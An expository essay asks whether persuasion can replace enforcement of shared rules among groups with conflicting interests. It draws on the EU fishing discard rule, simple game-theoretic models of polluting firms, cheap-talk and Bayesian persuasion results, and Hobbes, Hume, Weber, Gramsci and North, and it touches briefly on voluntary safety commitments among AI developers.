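# Can persuasion replace enforcement? Compliance with shared rules among groups whose interests conflict

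## What it means for persuasion to replace enforcement

Political theorists have long asked whether persuasion can replace enforcement, and economists, lawyers and psychologists now study the question too. It concerns rules shared by groups whose interests conflict, such as a catch limit among fishing fleets or an arms limit among states. Thomas Hobbes held that promises in such conditions need force behind them; others have relied on argument, shared belief or a sense of duty. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, find a similar split in writing about law, where some scholars assume that somebody can impose penalties and others assume that people naturally value fairness and obeying the law. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion and what would prove that it had worked without enforcement.

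The European Union's landing obligation for fishing crews is one example. A net rarely brings up only the fish a skipper wants. Under the rule, phased in from 2015 and fully in force since 2019, crews must, with some exemptions, keep all fish of the species under catch limits, bring them ashore and count them against their quotas, rather than throw the unwanted ones back. Complying costs crews money. Low-value fish take up room in the hold and time on deck, and a skipper who discards them can fill the quota with more valuable fish. Where several species swim together, the quota for one may run out long before the others, and a crew that complies may then have to stop fishing with the rest of its quota unused.

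Hardly anyone can see who obeys the EU's rule against discarding fish at sea. The European Commission's *Sustainable fishing in the EU* (2026) explains that crews are unlikely to discard fish while an inspector is on deck, and inspectors in port cannot tell what was thrown overboard. Surveillance from aircraft cannot reliably identify species or size. National authorities therefore seldom impose sanctions, and discard rates have not changed since the rule took effect. EU law lists a "culture of compliance" among the foundations of fisheries control, so persuasion was part of the plan. But this case is a poor test of persuasion, because the Commission also reports low buy-in across the industry, which suggests that few fishers ever came to believe in the rule. By January 2028, vessels of 18 metres or more that pose a risk of non-compliance must carry cameras.

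*Study supporting the evaluation of the landing obligation* (2025), from the EU's climate and infrastructure agency, CINEA, found isolated successes and suggested better enforcement, targeted funding and more engagement with the fishing sector. All three might change what a skipper does at sea, but only engagement could do so by persuasion.

### What counts as persuasion

Compliance means doing what a rule requires, whatever the motive. Acceptance means believing that the rule is justified or that one ought to obey it. A skipper who follows a rule to land every fish only because a camera is filming the deck complies without accepting the rule. Another skipper may accept the rule as fair but still break it by dumping a box of small whiting overboard at the end of a bad week. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009) also separate the two in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*,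 treating the sense of obligation as a cause of actual obedience. This matters for evidence because survey answers about whether people feel obliged to pay their taxes cannot show that they pay.

Legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to make rules and to expect obedience. It can lead people to follow a rule they dislike because they defer to whoever made it or to the way it was made. It can also lead them to follow bad rules, and Levi and colleagues point out that governments have often drawn on it to win support for morally dubious practices.

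Persuasion uses communication to change what people believe or value, without changing the material payoffs of obeying. A biologist who shows fishers that unrecorded discards spoil the data used to set next year's quotas is trying to persuade them, and so is a priest who tells them that waste is a sin. Propaganda is organised, one-sided persuasion of a mass audience by a state or a movement. An ideology is a shared set of beliefs about how society works and what people owe each other, which gives its holders reasons to obey. Propaganda can spread an ideology, but so can parents or older crew members.

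Enforcement means detecting breaches of a rule and penalizing those who commit them. Both are necessary, and the landing obligation lacks the first, since it carries legal penalties but breaches are almost never detected. Warnings also count as enforcement, even though they are a form of communication. A letter telling a skipper to expect more inspections works because the skipper expects a penalty for breaking the rule, and it will stop working once the skipper learns that no inspector is coming.

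Compensation works by changing the payoffs, though it is easy to mistake for persuasion because it looks friendly. A government that pays for more selective nets, or buys the unwanted fish at a decent price, may bring a whole fleet into compliance without issuing a single fine or changing anyone's opinion about discarding.

Bargaining is harder to tell from persuasion, since both consist of talk. The political theorist Jon Elster (2000) drew a distinction in *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* that many others have used. As *Argumentative hypocrisy and constituent debates* recounts it, arguing is judged by whether its claims are true and its principles right. Bargaining relies on threats and promises, which the listener judges by whether they are credible. EU governments may swap fishing quotas with each other, and a minister who offers sole in return for cod is bargaining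 even if the offer comes in a speech about solidarity. A rough way to sort mixed cases is to ask whether the words would still sway the listener if the speaker could neither help nor harm the listener.

Social pressure can be a form of enforcement, even though neighbours apply it instead of officials. If the other crews in a harbour find out who discards fish, and stop sharing news of where the fish are or stop drinking with the offender, they have detected a breach and punished it. Stories about small communities that live in harmony without police often leave this out. According to *Ideology and Institutions*, cheating is rare in close-knit trade, where people deal with one another repeatedly, because it is unprofitable. Guilt differs from shame in front of the harbour because it does not depend on anyone else finding out. A skipper who feels bad about a discard that nobody saw, and so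 does not repeat it, is acting on a belief.

### A test in three parts

Persuasion has replaced enforcement only if the rule costs the group something, breaches would go unpunished, and the group still complies over time.

The requirement that compliance make a group give something up draws heavily on a dispute about treaties. One school of lawyers and political scientists observed that states mostly keep their agreements although enforcement plays little part, and concluded that persuasion and argument were the main forces at work. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept the observation but reject the inference, because states choose which treaties to make and rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to see broken. They imagine a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them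 in the district that cut rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may simply have switched to easier pieces. On this view, compliance has to be judged against a treaty's "depth of cooperation", the extent to which it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a country promises to cut a tariff it had already planned to cut, keeping that promise is no evidence that promises affect what states do.

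Punishment, in this test, includes penalties from any source, whether a court, angry neighbours in the harbour, or a treaty partner who raises its own tariffs in response to a broken promise. A lack of fines doesn't show that breaches go unpunished. If cameras covered every deck and every skipper knew it, there might be no fines because nobody would take the risk. Applying the test therefore requires knowing both what would happen to somebody who broke the rule and what the members of the group believe would happen, since fear of inspectors can keep people in line just as well when it is unfounded.

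To replace enforcement, persuasion has to sustain compliance over time. In *Cheating Ourselves*, the economist Joel Slemrod expects that if a tax relied on duty alone, some dutiful people would pay but many others would not, and the number of dutiful people would shrink as they saw the others take advantage of them. Conditional cooperators, who comply only if they expect enough others to comply, may do so for a season and then give up, so good compliance in the first month proves little. The period needed varies by rule, but it has to be long enough for people to learn what others are doing and to face the temptation to break the rule again. Enough of the group must also comply for the rule to achieve its purpose. Catch data, for example, will not be accurate if only a few skippers report honestly.

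Even a group that meets all three conditions may comply out of habit, or because its members haven't noticed how easy it would be to cheat. Attributing their compliance to persuasion requires a comparison with people the message did not reach.

Much of what is called voluntary compliance does not show persuasion replacing enforcement, because penalties back it. Officials in the United States describe compliance with federal taxes as voluntary. *What Does Voluntary Tax Compliance Mean?* explains that they mean taxpayers do what the law requires without direct compulsion from the revenue service. Compliance is still a legal duty, and penal sections of the tax code reinforce it. The Tax Court has dismissed the more literal reading, that compliance is optional, as "arrogant sophistry". In *Why We Need a New Theory of Government*, Levi uses a more exact term, quasi-voluntary compliance, for compliance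 that comes from a willingness to cooperate but is backed by coercion.

In such a system persuasion supplements enforcement. Levi and colleagues argue that a government can spend less on watching and punishing its citizens if they regard it as legitimate. But they also argue that a citizen's own fear of detection matters less than the belief that the authorities will catch and punish those who cheat. Removing the penalties may therefore make some willing people less willing to comply.

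Persuasion can also win support for creating enforcement where none exists. Skippers who discard fish because their rivals do might vote for cameras on every boat, including their own, to stop those rivals from undercutting them. Persuading them to vote this way would perhaps achieve more than any appeal to conscience could, but it would not show that they would comply without the cameras. If anything, they want the cameras because they doubt that the fleet would comply without them.

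### Four degrees of conflict

The further the groups' interests diverge, the more persuasion has to accomplish. In pure coordination, they do not diverge at all. Drivers need to settle on one side of the road, and hardly any of them care which. Once everyone knows the rule, a driver who breaks it is among the first to suffer, so announcing it is nearly enough. (The rule of the road therefore cannot pass the test above, since drivers give up nothing by obeying it.) Downs and colleagues contrast coordination games with mixed-motive games, in which there is a serious danger that one party will exploit another.

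The simplest conflict of that kind is a social dilemma, in which everyone does better if all comply, but each does better by breaking the rule. In a drought, every household gains if the whole town stops watering its lawns, but any one household gains a little more by watering its own after dark. A household that does this is a free rider, because it benefits from others' compliance without complying itself. In a social dilemma, at least, everyone wants the same rule, so persuasion only has to get them to follow it.

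Groups with conflicting interests often want different rules. Neighbours on a private lane may all want the potholes filled but disagree about who should pay. The family at the far end, which drives the whole length every day, favours equal shares, while the family beside the main road thinks each household should pay according to how much of the lane it uses. Both families would prefer either scheme to a ruined lane. If the neighbours rely on persuasion, they must first agree on one scheme and then persuade the family that lost the argument to keep to it. That family now has a grievance as well as the ordinary temptation not to pay.

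The hardest case is a rule that leaves one group worse off even when everyone obeys. If a town orders its bars to close at eleven, residents can sleep, but bar owners lose their best hours even if all their competitors close too. Learning that everyone else is complying might reassure a household in a drought, but it doesn't make up the bar owner's loss. Persuasion would have to change what the owner cares about, or convince the owner that the town has the right to decide. Arrangements that benefit some people can create permanent losers, and Levi criticizes much of the theory of institutions for overlooking them and so making no provision for compensating them. Compensation would reduce the conflict. An owner who received enough would gain from the scheme as a whole, and the only remaining problem would be the temptation to keep serving after eleven.

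The same rule can conflict with some groups' interests more than others'. For a skipper with ample quota for everything in the net, the landing obligation may be a social dilemma, since better data should mean better quotas for all in the long run. For a skipper who uses up the quota for one species by spring, it may be only a loss.

Rules for AI safety raise the same question because the companies they would bind compete with one another and do much of their work out of sight. A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, spends time and money testing a model for severe dangers and may lose customers to a rival that skips the tests. Several developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will test for and limit severe risks, and have made voluntary commitments, which are public promises that carry no legal penalty if broken.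 A rule between countries would also bind governments, which would have to restrain their companies and perhaps their armed forces. No central power exists to enforce such a rule on states, a difficulty that Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, describes for international rules in general. The degree of conflict is also open to dispute. If all the developers fear the same disaster, they face a social dilemma over a common limit. But a company or country that has fallen behind may expect the limit to keep it behind and leave it worse off even if everyone obeys.

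## Game theory: which conflicts of interest talk can settle

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It lets researchers quantify the temptation to break a shared rule, and so calculate how strong persuasion would have to be for a group to do without enforcement.

### Ten firms on a lake

Suppose ten firms draw water from one lake and discharge their waste into it. A rule requires each firm to treat its waste, which costs it 6 (in thousands of euros a month). When one firm treats its waste, the lake becomes a little cleaner, which is worth 1 to each of the ten firms, including the one that paid. If all ten comply, each receives 10, pays 6 and ends up with 4. If only one firm breaks the rule, it receives 9 from the others' efforts and pays nothing.

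| Other firms complying | Payoff from complying | Payoff from breaking the rule | Gain from breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 5 |

A firm always earns 5 more by breaking the rule, because it saves 6 and loses only the 1 it would have gained from its own treatment. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do. If every firm breaks the rule, each gets 0 instead of the 4 it would have had if all had complied.

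If the firms meet beforehand, each may promise to comply and believe the others' promises. A firm that had expected nobody else to comply faced a payoff of −5 for complying and 0 for not complying. After the meeting, it expects 4 if it complies and 9 if it doesn't. The promises have improved its prospects, but it still gains 5 by not complying.

Talk might instead correct a firm's view of the facts. A firm that learned that treating its own waste was worth 7 to it, not 1, would comply out of self-interest. But every firm wants the others to believe this, whether or not it is true. *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas* (Cox and Stoddard, 2018) analyses a game in which each player holds a private clue about whether the common benefit is high or low, and no player's own clue is favourable enough to make contributing worthwhile. If players believed one another's reports,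 every player would report good news, since doing so carries no penalty and encourages the others to contribute. Listeners who understand this ignore the reports, and talk cannot raise contributions in any equilibrium (a set of choices that no player would gain by changing alone). Laboratory subjects were more truthful than this analysis implies, though less so as the reward for exaggerating grew.

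Persuasion can also work on conscience. Let m be the discomfort the firm's managers would feel at breaking the rule, measured in the same units as the money. Let p be the chance of detection and F the fine. A firm that breaks the rule gains 5 and expects to lose m + pF, so it complies if m + pF is at least 5. Economists often leave m out. Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), in *Laws and Authority*, grant that guilt or fear of God can make lawbreaking less attractive, and count this among the foundations of civilised societies, but set it aside to study how else a law might work.

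In theory, persuasion and enforcement can substitute for each other. With a fine of 50 and no conscience (m = 0), inspectors must catch 10% of breaches for the fine to deter people. If a campaign raises m to 2, they need to catch only 6%, and once m reaches 5, no inspection is needed.

In practice, the effects of conscience and an expected fine may not add up. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, point to some evidence from private contracts that coercive sanctions crowd out the parties' own ways of keeping to a deal. If conscience reacts similarly, an expected fine of 3 might cut m from 4 to 1, leaving the firm as likely to pollute as before. People also don't switch from breaking a rule to keeping it at a precise point. Hernández, Neeman and Zultan (2023), in *Deterrence of Unwanted Behavior*, offered laboratory subjects a choice between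 a safe payment of 5 and a forbidden-fruit gamble with a 60% chance of losing 30 and a 40% chance of winning 30. The gamble lost 6 on average, yet subjects took it a third of the time. In a large population, then, compliance probably rises gradually as m + pF passes the temptation.

### The least persuaded firm

Suppose a campaign has raised m to 6 in nine of the firms but has not persuaded the managers of the tenth, where m is still 0. Nine firms comply and the tenth does not, even though the average of 5.4 looks like enough.

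How much this matters depends on the rule. If the aim is a cleaner lake, compliance by nine firms achieves most of it. But a town downstream may drink the water, and a single discharge of some poisons is enough to make it undrinkable. A rule against such discharges fails unless every firm keeps it, so its success depends on the firm whose temptation most exceeds its conscience. Raising m from 6 to 60 in the other nine would not protect the town. It would not reduce the necessary penalty either, because pF must still reach 5 to deter the tenth firm.

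Persuasion could still reduce the number of firms that need watching, provided the inspectors know which ones have not been persuaded. Hernández and colleagues show why it helps to watch fewer firms. Suppose none of ten firms would comply out of conscience, the fine for a breach is 10, and the inspectors can catch a quarter of all breaches. If they spread their visits evenly, each firm expects to lose 2.5 by polluting, which is too little to deter it, so all ten pollute. If they openly concentrate on five firms and catch half of the breaches there, those five expect to lose 5 and comply. Hernández and colleagues find that concentration helps when the temptation to pollute is strong and can backfire when it is weak.

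Firms also differ in their costs. An old plant that must pay 9 to treat its waste faces a temptation of 8, so its managers might pollute even if, with an m of 7, they feel worse about it than anyone else on the lake. A modern plant with a cost of 3 needs an m of only 2 to comply. A survey of attitudes could therefore rank the firms wrongly by how likely they are to comply. A firm with a cost of 12 would lose 2 even if everyone complied, like the bar owner facing an early closing time.

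### How compliance spreads and unravels

So far, the temptation to pollute has been 5 no matter how many other firms comply. For conditional cooperators, m depends on what others do. Suppose managers feel 1 unit of guilt about polluting for every other firm that complies. Each firm will then comply if at least five others do. Everyone complying is now an equilibrium, and so is everyone polluting.

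McAdams (2008), in *Beyond the Prisoners' Dilemma*, calls this situation an Assurance game and complains that legal scholars have neglected it. Promises can help here, because a firm that believes the others has no reason to break its own word. Persuasion that creates even this conditional conscience therefore turns a problem that promises cannot solve into one that they might. But a promise doesn't prove that a firm means to comply, since a firm that means to cheat also gains 1 from every firm it talks into complying.

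In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) models what happens when people need different amounts of reassurance before they act. He defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to compliance with a rule. If 100 firms have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the firm with threshold 0 complies unprompted. That is enough for the firm with threshold 1 to comply, those two are enough for the firm with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 comply.

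Suppose all 100 firms comply, and then the firm with threshold 50 leaves for good, perhaps because a new owner doesn't care about the rule. The firm with threshold 99 now sees only 98 others complying, so it leaves. The firm with threshold 98 then sees only 97 and leaves too, and this continues down to the firm with threshold 51, which needs 51 others and sees 50. The firms with thresholds from 0 to 49 remain. The most demanding of them needs 49 others and has 49, so compliance settles at 50 firms. If the firm with threshold 99 had left first instead, the other 99 would have stayed, whereas losing the firm with threshold 0 would have led all the others to leave.

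The average willingness of a group is therefore a poor guide to what the group will do. Granovetter changes a single threshold in his crowd, from 1 to 2, and the riot stops with one rioter. In the equivalent group of firms, a campaign that made the fifty most reluctant firms somewhat more willing could achieve nothing, while talking to one of the two firms at threshold 2 might bring in all the rest. In another of Granovetter's examples, thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people out of 100 join in when the standard deviation is just under 12.2, and nearly everyone does when it is just above, because the slightly wider spread gives enough people low thresholds to keep the chain going.

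These results assume that everyone can see what everyone else is doing. Where breaches are hidden, as with fish discarded at sea, people respond to what they believe others are doing, so a false rumour that one firm has stopped complying could do nearly as much damage as the firm actually stopping.

### What a speaker with an interest can convey

Firms usually hear from others too, such as a regulator or campaign group that may know more than the firms do about the harm at stake, and may also want more from them than they want to give. Economists have studied how much a rational listener will believe such a speaker.

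Suppose a water agency knows how toxic the waste is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The firms want their level of precaution to match the toxicity. The agency, which also answers to the town, wants them to go further by a fixed amount, called its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the level of precaution taken and the level that side wanted. The agency can say anything, and nobody can check whether it is true.

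The firms could not believe an exact report. If they took the agency's number at face value, the agency would add its bias, and the firms, knowing this, would subtract it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in equilibrium the speaker reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. With a bias of 0.1, the agency can credibly send two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The firms respond with precautions of 0.15 and 0.65, the midpoints of the two intervals. When the toxicity is exactly 0.3, the agency would like a precaution of 0.4, which is halfway between these. It therefore prefers the lower precaution when the toxicity is below 0.3 and the higher one when it is above, so it has nothing to gain by lying.

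For a bias of b, the dividing line between two messages falls at 1/2 − 2b. As the bias grows, the line moves down and the alarming message covers more cases. At a bias of 1/4 the line reaches zero, and the agency would sound the alarm whatever it knew, so its message would convey nothing. A third message becomes possible only when the bias is below 1/12, according to the thresholds in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025). *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) restates the result that a single exchange can convey the full truth only when there is no bias.

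As a speaker's known conflict of interest with the listeners grows, the speaker's messages thus become vaguer and eventually useless. The conflict also hurts the speaker, because the firms discount the agency's alarm even when the waste is as toxic as it could be. The agency would do better to send someone whose interests are closer to those of the firms, such as an engineer from one of their plants.

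The agency could also offer evidence it doesn't control. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which tests to order and which witnesses to question, but must report the full result honestly. The judge would acquit everyone if she had no evidence, and would convict only the 30 guilty defendants after a perfect investigation.

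The prosecutor can do better with a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the model assumes that the judge convicts when the odds are even. She therefore convicts 60 defendants, even though she knows how and why the prosecutor designed the test. She gains nothing from the test, because she decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

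So a persuader with a known interest can persuade a fully rational listener, but only by giving up the power to hide or distort the evidence. The water agency, for example, might publish the design of a toxicity study before it begins and release the results whatever they are. The study would also have to find some of the waste safe, because rational listeners' beliefs must average out, across the possible results, to what they believed at the start. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions only because the same test proves the other 40 defendants innocent. If the listener would already decide in the persuader's favor, the persuader does best to say nothing. A judge who thought 60% of defendants guilty would convict them all, so an informative test could only reduce the number of convictions.

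Few speakers can bind themselves completely. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models partial commitment, where a central bank sometimes issues its official report and sometimes whatever message the country's leader prefers, and the firm reading it cannot tell which it has received. Real listeners may also not be fully rational. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) keeps the preferences of the cheap-talk model but assumes listeners who do not update their beliefs as probability theory requires. It finds that a persuader who can commit to evidence always gains by releasing it in stages. Organised propaganda may therefore achieve more than the prosecutor can. But changing a belief affects compliance only if the choice depends on that belief. If a firm's managers don't care about the town, it will keep polluting even after a study convinces them that the pollution does harm there.

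### Repeated play

The ten firms meet in the same lake every month, and that can change their calculations. Suppose they all comply until somebody breaks the rule, after which nobody complies again. A breaker gets 9 this month and 0 from then on, whereas a firm that complies gets 4 every month. If a firm values next month's money at 90% of this month's, and so on into the future, the months of cooperation it would lose are worth 36 today. It will not give up 36 to gain 5. (Cooperation can survive as long as next month's money counts for at least five-ninths of this month's.)

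This works only if the others are likely enough to notice a breach, with a chance of about 14% needed at a value of 36. The arrangement also needs to have no known end date. If everyone knows which month is the last, nobody has a reason to comply in it, so there is nothing to lose by breaching in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Cox and Stoddard use this argument to extend their result about useless talk to any fixed number of rounds. The arrangement also does not work on the firm with a cost of 12, which would be better off if the agreement ended.

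Repeating a game makes compliance possible but not certain. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, show that when the game is repeated without end, full cooperation and no cooperation can usually both be equilibria. They also study goods that require a minimum total contribution, which players can reach in many ways. Richer players may then want everyone to contribute the same amount, while poorer players may want everyone to contribute the same proportion of what they have. Somebody then has to get the players to expect the same outcome, but doesn't need to change anyone's character.

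### Law as a focal point

Richard McAdams, a law professor, thinks law often helps people coordinate by shaping what they expect of each other. In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000), he argues that solving cooperation problems requires changing the payoffs, while solving coordination problems requires only the right expectations. A focal point is an outcome that stands out, so each person expects the others to choose it. A law can make an outcome focal by publicly naming it, even if nobody threatens a penalty.

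The theory also covers some conflicts of interest. Suppose two people want to meet, but each prefers a different place. Each gets 2 for meeting at the place they prefer, 1 for meeting at the other and 0 for missing each other. If they can only guess, in equilibrium each goes to the place they prefer two times in three and gets two-thirds on average. If an announcement names one place, even the person who wanted the other place gets 1. The neighbours who disagree about how to pay for their lane are in a similar position when they choose a scheme.

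The conflict is sharper when two drivers meet at a crossing and each wants the other to stop, though both want to avoid a crash. If a bystander waves one of them through, the other waits because he expects that driver to go, even though the bystander has no power to punish him and may have no right to direct traffic. McAdams explains the courts of medieval Iceland in the same way. They had no police, so a winner had to rely on relatives to impose a judgment by force. Both families could infer from a ruling which side was likely to stand firm and find allies, so the loser had reason to give way even if he thought the court was wrong. In a laboratory version of this conflict, McAdams and Nadler's *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (2003) found that even a message chosen at random tended to produce the outcome it named.

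This is a limited kind of persuasion. The losing driver stops for fear of the other car, not because he has come to think the rule fair. McAdams describes law as steering "second-party" sanctions, the penalties that people impose directly on each other. A ban on smoking can work without officials because smokers expect non-smokers to make a scene. But drivers will ignore a white line painted so far to one side of the road that cars no longer fit. Some people also have nothing to fear from a clash. An exceptionally good fighter may prefer to fight over every disputed load of firewood, and McAdams concedes that only sanctions will restrain such a person.

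It is also unclear where the shared expectations come from. *Compliance on the Cheap*, a review of McAdams's later book in The New Rambler, notes that most drivers in one Indian town treat stop signs as suggestions, although similar signs work well elsewhere. A sign coordinates drivers only where they already expect one another to obey it. On the lake, an announcement would do nothing about a one-off temptation of 5. It could help if repetition, or a conscience that depends on what others do, has already made compliance one of several possible equilibria.

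### Is repeated play a form of enforcement?

There is a good case that it is, because the other firms detect the breach and the breaker loses by it. In the formula m + pF, the lost cooperation worth 36 replaces the fine, and the chance that the others notice replaces p. Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, describes each party as weighing its gain from a violation against its loss if the other side discovers the violation and ends the agreement. A polluter deciding whether to risk an inspection makes much the same calculation.

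The case against calling this enforcement is that no one has to act as an enforcer, pay for inspectors or be trusted with the power to fine. Telser's parties have no judge to establish that a breach took place or to set damages, and either party can only end the agreement. The firms that stop treating their waste after a breach may not intend to punish anyone. They no longer expect the others to comply, so they save the 6 that treatment would cost them.

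Mailath and colleagues blur the distinction further by treating law itself as cheap talk. A new statute does not change what a judge or a jailer physically can do. Lawbreakers go to prison because police, judges and jailers expect one another to act on the statute, and without that expectation, the statute has no effect. Connecticut long had a law against selling and using contraceptives, but shops sold them openly. On this view, the state's fines would depend on coordinated expectations, as does the firms' threat to stop cooperating.

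Repeated play does not show that persuasion has replaced enforcement, because each firm complies for fear of what the others will do to it, and the test for replacement counts penalties from any source. Someone who wants to know whether the lake needs a court or a police force can still reasonably count it as success without enforcement. Fear and conscience are easier to tell apart when a firm is about to close down. The firm has no future cooperation to lose, so if it keeps treating its waste until the last day, with no inspector checking, its managers are probably acting on conscience.

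## Political theories of obedience: fear, belief and ideology

Political theorists argued about fear and conscience long before anyone modeled them mathematically. They mostly asked why people obey a government at all, which is a broader question than why a firm treats its waste. But every government rules groups whose interests conflict, and theorists have disagreed for centuries about what, besides force, could get such groups to follow the same rules.

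### Hobbes and the sword

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Nobody is therefore strong enough to be safe alone. Everyone can recognise what he calls the laws of nature, such as justice, mercy and treating others as one would like to be treated, but partiality, pride and the desire for revenge pull against them. Promising to obey these laws does not weaken those passions, so Hobbes concludes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words".

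Hobbes also grants, though this premise gets less attention, that people keep the laws of nature when they want to and can do so safely. Where no power is strong enough to protect them, those who keep the rules expose themselves to everyone who does not, and they may rightly rely on their own strength. Enforcement therefore deters people who would cheat and also reassures people who would gladly comply if they could be sure of not suffering for it. This reassurance would matter even in a population where nearly everyone was decent. Much of Hobbes's war of all against all looks like an Assurance game in which cooperation has failed.

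Hobbes's argument shows that people need security from some source, but he moves quickly from there to a single ruler with overwhelming power. The argument is also of little use to groups that want different rules. Levi objects that Hobbes imagined a homogeneous population, happy to obey an authoritarian government in exchange for safety, and that no real government can count on compliance just because it keeps the peace. People who all want protection from invaders may still disagree about who should pay for the army.

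### Hume and the soldiers

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), David Hume is surprised at how easily the few govern the many. Because the governed outnumber their rulers, he reasons, they always have force on their side, and the rulers must therefore depend on opinion. He applies this even to military despotisms. An emperor of Rome might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, against their will, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

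Hume considers the objection that subjects obey a tyrant out of fear. One man's strength reaches only a little way, so nobody would fear a tyrant who had no other source of authority. People fear him because they think others will carry out his orders. Their fear is real, but it depends on an opinion that somebody holds for a reason other than fear.

At most, this proves that rulers must persuade their enforcers. In a kingdom of a million people with a guard of 5,000, the ruler has to win over half of one per cent of the population. The rest could overwhelm the guards if they all rose together, but the ruler can prevent this without making them believe in anything, as long as each of them expects the others to stay at home.

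Even the guards may need less persuading than the argument suggests, because Hume uses "opinion" broadly. It includes the belief that a ruler has a right to power, which is acceptance in the sense used here. It also includes the belief that the existing government is as advantageous as any other the country could easily get, and what he calls the "presumed opinion of others". Suppose each guard privately despises the emperor but expects the other guards to kill anyone who disobeys. All of them will obey, and each will be right about what the others would do. Their obedience rests on opinion, as Hume says, even though none of them accepts the emperor's right to rule. The police and jailers described by Mailath and colleagues, who act on a statute because they expect one another to, could be in the same position.

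Hume thought that penalties were necessary to govern people. In *Of the Origin of Government*, he writes that people often sacrifice large but distant interests to small, immediate temptations, and he calls this weakness incurable. Magistrates must therefore punish those who break the rules. He supposes that government began in war, when people followed a brave chieftain more or less voluntarily. Once the chieftain's successors had a revenue, they could reward their officers and punish the disobedient, and from then on they exacted submission from most of the community. Their soldiers had an "immediate and a visible interest" in supporting them, which seems to mean pay rather than belief.

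Opinion also limits what force can do. In Hume's example, the sultan could take any individual's life or fortune but could not impose a new tax, while the French king could tax as he pleased but would have endangered himself by threatening lives and property. Both had soldiers, but the people around them had different views of what a ruler was entitled to do, so each could enforce rules that the other could not.

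Hobbes would have accepted more of this than his reputation suggests. Later in *Leviathan* he urges sovereigns to have the people taught the grounds of sovereign authority, because fear of legal punishment cannot maintain that authority. Both men thought that a state needs force but cannot survive on force alone.

### Belief in the right to rule

The German sociologist Max Weber argued in *Economy and Society* (1922) that habit, self-interest and affection are too unreliable to sustain a system of rule, and that rulers therefore cultivate a belief in their legitimacy. He distinguished traditional, charismatic and rational-legal grounds for this belief (Levi, 2019, *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*). A peasant may obey a lord because the village always has, and a disciple may obey a prophet because of the prophet's extraordinary gifts. A taxpayer obeys an official she has never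 met because the official holds an office under the law.

Legal authority has an advantage where groups want different rules, because residents and bar owners who will never agree about closing at eleven may still agree that the town council decides. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler and Mentovich (2023) build on Weber, describing legitimacy as a sense of obligation together with trust in the authorities.

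This does not settle the disagreement if the groups also dispute who should decide. Levi reports that the political theorist David Beetham set three conditions for legitimate power: it follows established rules, rulers and subordinates share beliefs that can justify those rules, and there is evidence that the subordinates consent. The second condition is likely to be the hardest to meet among people whose interests conflict.

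Weber did not treat belief as a substitute for force either. He defined the state by its successful claim to a monopoly of legitimate physical force. He also noticed that a ruler and his officials may share such an obvious interest against everyone else that they need not appear legitimate to their subjects. The ruler still has to keep the officials' loyalty, as Hume said of a ruler's guards.

### Gramsci and North on ideology

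Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist leader, wanted to know why workers in western Europe had not followed the Russian example and overthrown their rulers. In notebooks he wrote between 1929 and 1935, while imprisoned by Mussolini's government, he explained it by hegemony, a kind of leadership in which a ruling class gets other classes to see the world in its terms. Schools, churches, newspapers and clubs spread this outlook until people take it for common sense. A worker who has absorbed it may regard the distribution of property as a fact of life, and so never ask whether to respect it.

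Gramsci held that hegemony requires concessions as well as persuasion. The leading class must take account of other groups' interests and make real economic sacrifices for them, as long as these do not threaten its own control of the economy. He also thought coercion was needed to discipline those who do not consent and to deal with crises in which consent fails. A historian using his theory could therefore explain a quiet working class by newspapers, wage rises, the police or all three at once. This makes his account realistic, but it also makes the contribution of persuasion hard to isolate.

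In *Structure and Change in Economic History* (1981), the American economist Douglass North pointed out that people who calculated only their own gains and losses would cheat, steal and shirk much more than real people do. No state could afford enough police to stop them. North concluded that economists needed a theory of ideology to explain why people pass up chances to free ride.

North argues that an ideology saves people effort by giving them a simplified picture of how the world works, including a judgement about whether it is fair. Someone who believes that property owners came by their land fairly will leave the apples on the tree even when nobody is around. Such a belief reduces the enforcement a rule needs, as conscience does among the firms on the lake.

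Relying on ideology to resolve conflicts of interest has two difficulties. First, North thought that people in different places and occupations develop different ideologies because their experience differs, and that they revise their views when experience keeps contradicting them. Landlords and tenants may each have a sincere view of what is fair, and the tenants' view may give them a reason to withhold the rent. Second, ideology can help a group overcome free riding among its own members and so make it a more formidable opponent of another group.

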